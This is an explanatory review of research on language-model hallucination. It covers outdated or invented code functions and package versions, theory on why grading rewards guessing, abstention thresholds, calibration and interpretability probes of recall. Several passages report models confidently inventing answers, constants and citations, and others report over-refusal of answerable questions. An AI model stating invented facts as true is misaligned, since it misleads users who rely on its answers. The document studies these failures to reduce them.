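The last column somewhat overstates how often models invent parameters, because some functions accept parameters that their official definition does not list. The models did much better when they wrote a call than when they listed all of a function's parameters. Of the parameters that GPT-5.5 used in PyTorch calls, 1.5% came from another version and 2.5% had never existed. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that a model writing code includes only the parameters it is most confident about, whereas a request for the full list forces it to give an answer for all of them.

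The paper concludes that the errors come mostly from confusion among real functions and versions, not from invention. Its data only partly support this. GPT-5.5 picked a wrong but real PyTorch function more often than it invented one, but Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite. In the parameter task, unrecorded parameters outnumber those from another version in every row above.

Similar mistakes turn up in real projects. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which draws on repository histories, developers' conversations with AI and interviews, found 36 cases of a wrong function or interface and 32 of wrong parameters. It counted calls to nonexistent functions separately. One developer suspected a type error in a call to `selectRelevantChunks()`, but the code should have called `selectChunks()`. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct calls.

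### Facts that used to be true

A model's outdated recollection of a library was correct for an earlier version. Maintainers rename functions, change their parameters and mark old functions as deprecated, meaning they still work but developers should stop using them. A model learns from code written for many versions. Its recollection can also be too new for a project, since many projects stay on old versions for years.

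An outdated function may be harder to catch than an invented one. It may appear thousands of times in the training data, in code that was correct when written, while an invented function may not appear at all. If a model has some internal sign of unfamiliarity, that sign could expose the invented function, but the outdated one would seem familiar. The outdated function may also pass a check that only confirms it exists, so it is more useful to check whether it is right for the version the project uses.

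Code that uses a deprecated function can also pass its tests. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored some tasks twice, once accepting deprecated functions and once rejecting them. With one method for adapting a model to a given software environment, 80.49% of attempts to migrate code passed the lenient test and 50.00% passed the strict one. So in about three out of ten attempts, the code worked but still used a deprecated function.

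Version numbers can go out of date in the same way. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten models write Python code for 1,000 tasks and state which version of each package to use. Of the tasks where a model gave versions, 36.70% to 55.70% included at least one version with a publicly catalogued security flaw. In the paper's leading example, a model recommended version 41.0.3 of the package cryptography, which exists and installs without an error but has seven known flaws.

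Such errors also involve information that was available before a model's training data ended. The versions that the models preferred were released 9 to 31 months before that point, and in 72% to 91% of cases the flaw was already public by the time the data ended. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training data, in which popular old versions appear often. An agent therefore can't assume that its older knowledge is current and look up only what came after its training.

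Naming the version in the prompt did not help the models in *LibEvoBench* either, but describing the required function raised their accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Old functions that still run are a particular problem for agents. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent consults documentation when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and a function that runs gives it no reason to suspect one.

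Even a model that is told about a library change may not apply it correctly. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (*When LLMs Lag Behind*, 2026) collected 270 recent changes to Python libraries and described each one to 11 models. About three quarters of the resulting programs adopted the change at least partly, but only 42.55% of those programs ran. When the prompt also included the full documentation, 66.36% ran. Most of the models were small or old, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so newer ones would probably do better.

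A model can also invent a name while replacing an outdated call. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a model that had to replace `setAudioStreamType`, a deprecated function for playing sound. It correctly chose the newer `setAudioAttributes`, which needs an object that describes the sound. To build that object, the model used the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist.

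## Why do models guess, and does their stated confidence match what they know?

A model that can't recall a constant's name or a paper's authors often writes something plausible instead of saying it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this to how developers train and grade models. Learning to imitate text makes some invention unavoidable at first, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" then reward guessing. Models can still decline to answer, and current ones differ widely in how often they do. On a test that tells them to answer only when confident, the model with the most correct answers gets about 22% of all questions wrong, while one with somewhat fewer correct answers gets about 5% wrong.

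### Why imitating text leads to errors

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and, ideally, invent less. Kalai and colleagues start with the base model and make the favourable assumption that its training text contains no errors.

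"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing a response with judging whether a response is valid. Half of the items to judge are valid responses from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. If there are E possible errors, the model accepts a response only when its probability exceeds 1/E.

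Mistakes in judging imply mistakes in writing. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes write it. The reasoning is less direct when it rejects valid responses. A good imitation of the training text gives the rejected responses, taken together, about the same total probability as the text does. But each valid response among them gets only a tiny probability, so most of that total has to fall on errors. The result is a lower limit on errors in writing:

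error rate ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

Here, V is the number of valid responses, and δ (delta) is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and the total probability those responses have in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no reason to favor any date, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, which is one divided by the number of wrong dates, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the judging task, so its judging error is 50%. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This matches the error rate of a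 model that picks a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The proof doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time, so a model that generates text another way would have the same problem if it also learned by fitting the training text.

### Facts that the training text mentions once

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns they can learn. Birthdays have none, so a model has to guess any date that wasn't in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts the training text left out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she saw only once. The next bird then has about a 50 in 1,000, or 5%, chance of belonging to a species she hasn't seen.

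The same reasoning applies to facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

The exact theorem subtracts corrections from the 20%. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. One correction is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. Another is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of statements, and comes to about 1.5 points. The base model must then be wrong at least 18% of the time, less δ. With only a million statements, the second correction grows to 11.8 points and the minimum falls to 7.7%, so the bound is useful only for large collections. For the larger collection, the bound is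 nearly tight, because there is a calibrated learning method that would be wrong at most about 20.1% of the time.

The theory fits the fact that models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats both many times. It also fits *GhostCite*'s finding that models invent more citations to recent works, since older works have had more time to be mentioned. But it fits citations in general less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version, that most publications appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists. Few should therefore be one-off facts, yet models often invent references.

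They suggest that a neural network may be a worse store of titles than a database. The theory allows for this, because a model can also misjudge responses when it represents the material poorly. Counting letters is a clearer example of poor representation. DeepSeek-V3, which reads tokens rather than single letters, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one D.

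### Why a model can still avoid inventing

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. In their proof, they put all possible models in one list and all possible questions in another. They then define the true answer to question 1 so that it differs from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 so that it differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

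This proof counts any output that differs from the truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Another theorem by Mohsin and colleagues concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, and allows only yes or no as an answer. So they show that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model has to invent answers to the questions it can't answer.

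Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what those cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would have limited use, but it would never invent anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about their paper, also rejects inevitability because models "can abstain when uncertain".

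The δ in the lower bound allows this. Suppose the base model in the birthday example replied "I don't know" about every person missing from its training data. It would make no errors about them, but it would no longer imitate the text, which states these people's birthdays. Its δ would rise to about 20%, and the bound would fall to zero. The bound therefore applies to models that imitate text closely, and post-training can make a model do so less closely.

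This is also why Kalai and colleagues write that well-behaved assistants should be poorly calibrated. They mean calibration to the training text. An assistant can write "I don't know" far more often than the text did and still be right about 80% of the claims it is 80% confident in.

### Why grading keeps models guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always a better strategy than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software problems and gives the same score to a wrong fix and a reply that expresses uncertainty. The exception is WildBench, but even its grading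 instructions might lead a grader to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it was wrong more than three times as often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from declining questions rather than knowing less.

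They also tried a simple way to reduce invented answers on the same questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table shows the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones, and rounding could put them off by about a percentage point.

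| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, after comparison | Wrong, after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For every model, the comparison removed more wrong answers than right ones. But it lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

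These results show that grading on accuracy rewards guessing. They don't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from this reward, because nobody in these experiments trained the same model under both kinds of grading. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers don't always go by accuracy alone.

### Stating the price of an error

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%.

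The penalty makes the threshold the break-even point. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.9. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering. At 90%, it gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. At 80%, it loses a point on average, so it should decline, even though it would probably have been right.

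Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it. The penalty should be stated because the right one depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for setting how confident it must be before answering. However, Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows one perfectly in a test might still use one that doesn't fit the stakes in ordinary use.

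### Calibration error

A threshold helps only if a model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. Calibration error measures the gap between the two. If a model makes 100 claims with 90% confidence and 70 are true, its calibration error on those claims is 20 percentage points.

With a 75% threshold, the model would state all 100 claims, since its 90% confidence is above it. If 90 claims were right and 10 wrong, as that confidence implies, it would score 90 − 10 × 3 = 60 points. But only 70 are right, so it would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20 points, less than if it had stated none of them.

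Most models express many levels of confidence, so researchers usually group claims by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by its number of claims. If the same model also made 300 claims with 60% confidence and 180 of them were true, the gap in that group would be zero, and the overall calibration error would be (100 × 20 + 300 × 0)/400 = 5 points. The average can therefore be low even when the gap is largest for the model's most confident claims.

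Calibration error alone also doesn't show how often a model invents answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that gets every answer wrong but has zero calibration error, because it attaches 0% confidence to each answer. A model that gets every answer right with 0% confidence never invents anything, yet it has the worst possible calibration error.

A consistent error in stated confidence is easy to correct. If a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a program can replace 90% with 70%. But finding the correct figure requires checked examples of the same kind of claim.

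### What post-training does to confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. They can use the probability it assigns to an answer or ask it to state its confidence as a number, and the two results often differ.

Work on the first kind goes back to at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues introduced two measures of self-assessment. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is its estimate of whether it knows the answer to a question. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models that Kadavath and colleagues trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a single setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint,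 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

Moon cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence in words or numbers. But Lin and colleagues had shown in 2022 that developers could train a model to state calibrated confidence.

More recently, Moon studied which stage of post-training changes confidence by comparing published checkpoints from each stage of four fully open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon tested them on 500 multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the option it chose. Preference training, in which a model learns to produce the responses that raters prefer, raised overconfidence in all four models, by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy barely changed.

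This increase seems to be mostly a change in the scale of the models' confidence. After Moon chose the best temperature for each version, calibration error differed by at most 1.5 points between the versions before and after preference training. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, changed by at most 0.016. So preference training made these models more confident overall without making their confidence much less informative. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022.

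Other training may affect confidence differently. Moon cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which confident errors became more common over Tulu 3's post-training stages. Two other 2026 studies found that later training can make confidence either more or less useful. Researchers can also look for signs of error in a model's activations, which sometimes contain information missing from its stated confidence.

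### How often current models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025), introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without tools, under instructions to answer only if confident because declining is better than being wrong. A separate model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

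The test reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. The denominator includes partly correct answers and refusals.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point per error.

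The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It doesn't give the share of answers that are wrong, since it leaves out every question that the model got right. To find the share of all questions answered wrongly, multiply the hallucination rate by the share not answered correctly:

wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

For example, when the test appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 49% of the questions (0.81 × 0.61). Only three of the 36 models tested then had a net score above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

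Scores have since risen a lot. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy. In the autumn 2026 ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54.

The ranking's summary doesn't give all the figures for each model, but most of the missing ones can be calculated from the definitions. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 68 − 46 = 22% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 32% that it answered wrongly, was therefore roughly 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and net score of 54 imply an accuracy of about 59%. Argon was not among the top three by net score, so its net score was at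 most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48% | 4% | about 2% to 4% |

Someone about to act on an answer most needs to know how often a model is wrong when it gives one. Leaving out partly correct answers, the rate is about 22 in 90 for Fable 5.1, or roughly one in four, and about one in 14 for Carbon. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but a user with no way to check its answers would have more reason to doubt each one. These rates apply to questions chosen to be difficult, so they would be too high for everyday facts.

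A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, even if that is most of the test. Anyone comparing models therefore needs both the accuracy and the hallucination rate.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

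The instruction in AA-Omniscience is vague about how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues tested exact thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report that the models declined more questions as the threshold rose "in all cases but one". But the models still answered too many questions at thresholds of 75% and 90%, where all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at the 90% threshold means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were correct.

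In November 2026, Moon examined whether a rise in abstention means that a model is following the rule. The main experiments used 12 checkpoints of the same four small open models and up to 1,000 short factual questions. Moon stated the rule in the words of Kalai and colleagues and sometimes added one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, this line raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by 0.8 points. Without it, the same increase lowered the share by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to decline more questions at a higher threshold.

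Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold. All but one of these prompts state a threshold of 75% in some form:

| Instruction | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Original rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original rule | 20% |
| Rule stated as a penalty of 3 points per error | 24% |
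| Rule that lists the points for each kind of reply | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Individual decisions were often inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%, unless the threshold changes its belief about the answer. On average, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of the questions, and the worst checkpoint broke it on 40%.

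The models may have understood the rule but not known how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed them their own earlier answers to 50 questions, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 80%, a model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Some seemed to rely partly on their own opinion of the answer rather than on the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to only 0.18.

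Larger open models did somewhat better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when told the probability, but raising the threshold increased its abstention on its own answers by only 3.4 points. OLMo 2 32B scored well above zero under the original rule at 75%, but its abstention rate also hardly varied with the threshold. Moon did not test frontier models, and the results of Kalai and colleagues suggest that those respond more. Even so, a high abstention rate isn't evidence that a model weighs its confidence against the threshold. If agents respond to checking instructions in the same way, telling one to look up anything it is less than 90% sure of might make it look things up more often without focusing on the doubtful recollections.

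An ordinary program can apply the threshold instead. Moon took each model's P(True) for its best guess, used graded answers to convert it into a realistic probability, and released the guess only if that probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions and were right on 71% of those. At 75%, they answered 17% and were right on 82%, and at 90%, they answered 4% and were right on 89%. With the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% of the questions whatever the threshold. The program clearly earned more points at 50%. At the higher thresholds, both methods scored close to what a model would earn by declining every question, partly because these small models knew few of the answers.

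The conversion also has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on one question set, TriviaQA, and applied it to the other, PopQA, the program released too many answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by withholding every answer. An agent that recalls package names in one step and server settings in the next might therefore need a separate conversion for each, and enough checked examples to fit both.

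## Do a model's internal states separate recall from invention?

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to which of its recollections are false, but its activations can contain more evidence. In small and mid-sized open models, probes are good at detecting invented facts about obscure people and places, but much worse at detecting errors based on real associations, such as the wrong birthplace for a famous person. Models sometimes answer a question even when their activations contain signs that it has no answer.

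### How researchers train a probe

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions and recorded its activations at the end of each question, before it began to answer. Each layer produces 2,048 numbers at that point. Kazei condensed them into 16 and fitted a weight to each, so that the weighted sum predicts whether the answer will be right. Kazei then tested this probe on questions that were not used to fit it.

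A probe can predict a model's errors accurately without detecting anything about what the model knows. If a test mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training, a probe could predict most of the errors from the year in the question. In Kazei's test, simple classifiers that saw only the text identified the questions about later events with about 95% accuracy. Kazei therefore trained classifiers on each question's wording, length, topic and expected difficulty, and counted only the probe's improvement over the best of these classifiers.

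That margin was only 2.4 percentage points for predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly. On PopQA, a larger set of factual questions, it was 4.4 points for the same model but 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Size does not explain the difference, because the margin was only 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B, a larger model than the Llama one. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from post-training. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 describe no such step. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the training of a single model.

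A model's output may already contain most of the information a probe finds. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) gave two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters the description of a hacking technique or software weakness and asked for its catalogue identifier. A response counted as wrong if it included an identifier that the catalogues didn't contain, so the task resembles recalling a package name. Adding activations to a classifier trained on the response, the token probabilities, repeated answers and the prompt raised its AUROC by only 0.002 for one model and 0.004 for the other.

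The identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for one of the models, which left little room for improvement. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and test questions, so the classifier may have learned which ones were false. On multiple-choice questions, the activations added more, 0.029 and 0.060.

A probe can also learn a pattern that matches truth only in its training examples. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated statements of the same kind. In some early layers, the probes' AUROC fell from nearly 1 to about 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement as truer than the true ones. Probes in the middle layers handled the negated statements well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also found that probes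 performed worse with negation or a different question dataset, but the formality of the wording made little difference.

Probes generalize better when they are trained on more kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on, but one of them scored 0.28 on other kinds. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends testing a probe on cases where truth differs from other properties the probe might be tracking. For recollections, the most important of these properties is familiarity.

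### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of familiarity in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They read the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

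Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature. The song title "Yellow Submarine" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine" differed in the same way.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features to test whether the model uses them, which a correlation alone can't show. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer nearly every question, even one about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects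 were weaker in two larger models.

The features seem to work partly through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. When a model recalls a fact about a person, some of its attention components collect the fact from the position of the person's name. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these components attend less to the name, so less information about the person reached the position where the model writes its answer.

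Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024. They tested which sport the model would give for Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When it continued a sentence about him without the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

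They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features connected with him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Artificially activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, once chess. Suppressing them during the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical".

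This explanation is incomplete. To get these effects, the researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Not every model declines by default. Qwen3-1.7B declined none of Kazei's 296 questions about older facts and got 156 of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals were on questions Kazei had classed as being about later events. Kazei searched 32,768 features of this model for one that marks invented answers and found none. One feature promoted the word "As", which begins the model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff". Pushing the activations toward refusal made nearly all of 30 wrong answers begin with "As", but only about a third became refusals.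 In the rest, the model still gave an answer.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their less famous co-authors, the model said it couldn't name one with confidence.

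In the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. They suppressed the "can't answer" features enough for the model to answer. Strongly suppressing the "known answer" features eventually made the model decline. These features had responded to the name, but answering the question required a particular fact about the person. Once the model had begun to answer, a famous paper from the right field was a reasonable guess.

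This could help explain why the invented references that Zhao and colleagues found in published papers tend to credit well-known researchers. A coding agent might make a similar mistake when it recalls a parameter of a popular library, because the library's name would be familiar even if the model hadn't learned that parameter. But these experiments used people, places, films and songs, so they don't show whether models treat software names the same way.

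A more specific signal would track whether the model knows the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues found one candidate, a feature that activates on text about unknown or undisclosed information. On questions that an older Gemma chat model answered instead of declining, this feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. That is better than chance, but too weak for an agent to rely on when choosing which answers to check.

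### Errors built from real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is using stored associations. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city often appear together in its training text. It would produce this error much as it would produce the correct answer, Honolulu. If so, a probe that detects the use of stored associations would accept both answers.

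To test this, Cheang and colleagues used the public database Wikidata to build 12,293 sentences for a model to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They gave these to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject's name. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the name and recorded how much its probabilities for the next token changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They called the other errors unassociated, meaning that the model would have given much the same probabilities without information about the subject. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

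The model's internal states were similar for correct answers and associated errors. In both, the subject's name produced strong activations in the early layers, attention carried a lot of information from the name in the middle layers, and the final activations varied widely across subjects. In unassociated errors, less information came from the name, and the final activations were more alike across subjects.

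The researchers then trained separate probes to distinguish each type of error from correct answers. They also tested two measures that don't use activations, the probability of the answer and the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives the AUROC for each:

| Method | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, Llama | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Best probe, Mistral | 0.63 | 0.92 |
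| Probability of the answer, Llama | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views, Llama | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probability of the answer distinguished associated errors from correct answers no better than chance. The best Llama probe did better, but it would still rank an associated error above a correct answer in about three of every ten pairs.

Training Llama to decline questions showed the same difference. The training set contained 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers. Llama then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly before the training. When the training used associated errors instead, Llama declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

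Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. Among the least popular subjects, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. An agent that mostly deals with well-known people, libraries and companies would probably make more of the errors that probes miss.

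The sorting method produces part of this result. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that attention to the name was bound to matter in associated errors, because they defined those errors by it. They point out that associated errors and correct answers also responded similarly to changes in the activations at the name and at the end of the sentence, which they had not used for sorting. But these activations are connected to attention, so they are not entirely independent evidence.

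The high scores for unassociated errors also need a comparison like Kazei's. Page views alone gave an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be how obscure the subject is, which a program could estimate without looking inside the model.

Some later work suggests that activations contain more than a sign of recall. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 models, then blocked the flow of information from the question's key words to the answer. In some cases, the probe's prediction changed, so it had depended on the connection between the question and the answer. In others, the prediction stayed the same and also changed little when the model read only the answer, so the probe was using information in the answer itself.

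The probe's verdicts depended on the question more often for popular subjects and for questions the model answered well, and on the answer alone more often for obscure subjects. So a probe can still find evidence when the model has little stored knowledge to use. But Luo and colleagues sorted cases by where the probe got its evidence, not by what caused the error, so their result doesn't show that a probe would detect a wrong birthplace for Obama.

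Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B fit less well with the view that activations show only recall. A probe trained on one set of questions to predict whether answers were correct kept, on average, 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when Kazei applied it to other sets. Most of Llama's margin over the text classifiers also remained after Kazei removed the refusals. However, Kazei didn't separate associated errors from other errors. The same kind of probe also didn't transfer in Qwen or Gemma, so how well activations track truth seems to depend on the model.

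### Errors made with high certainty

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can recall the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They asked each question six times and counted the fact as known only if all six answers were correct. Then they asked again with different introductory text, such as an ordinary request for help or an instruction to be accurate.

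In the main test, the new text led to errors on 4% to 14% of the known facts. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

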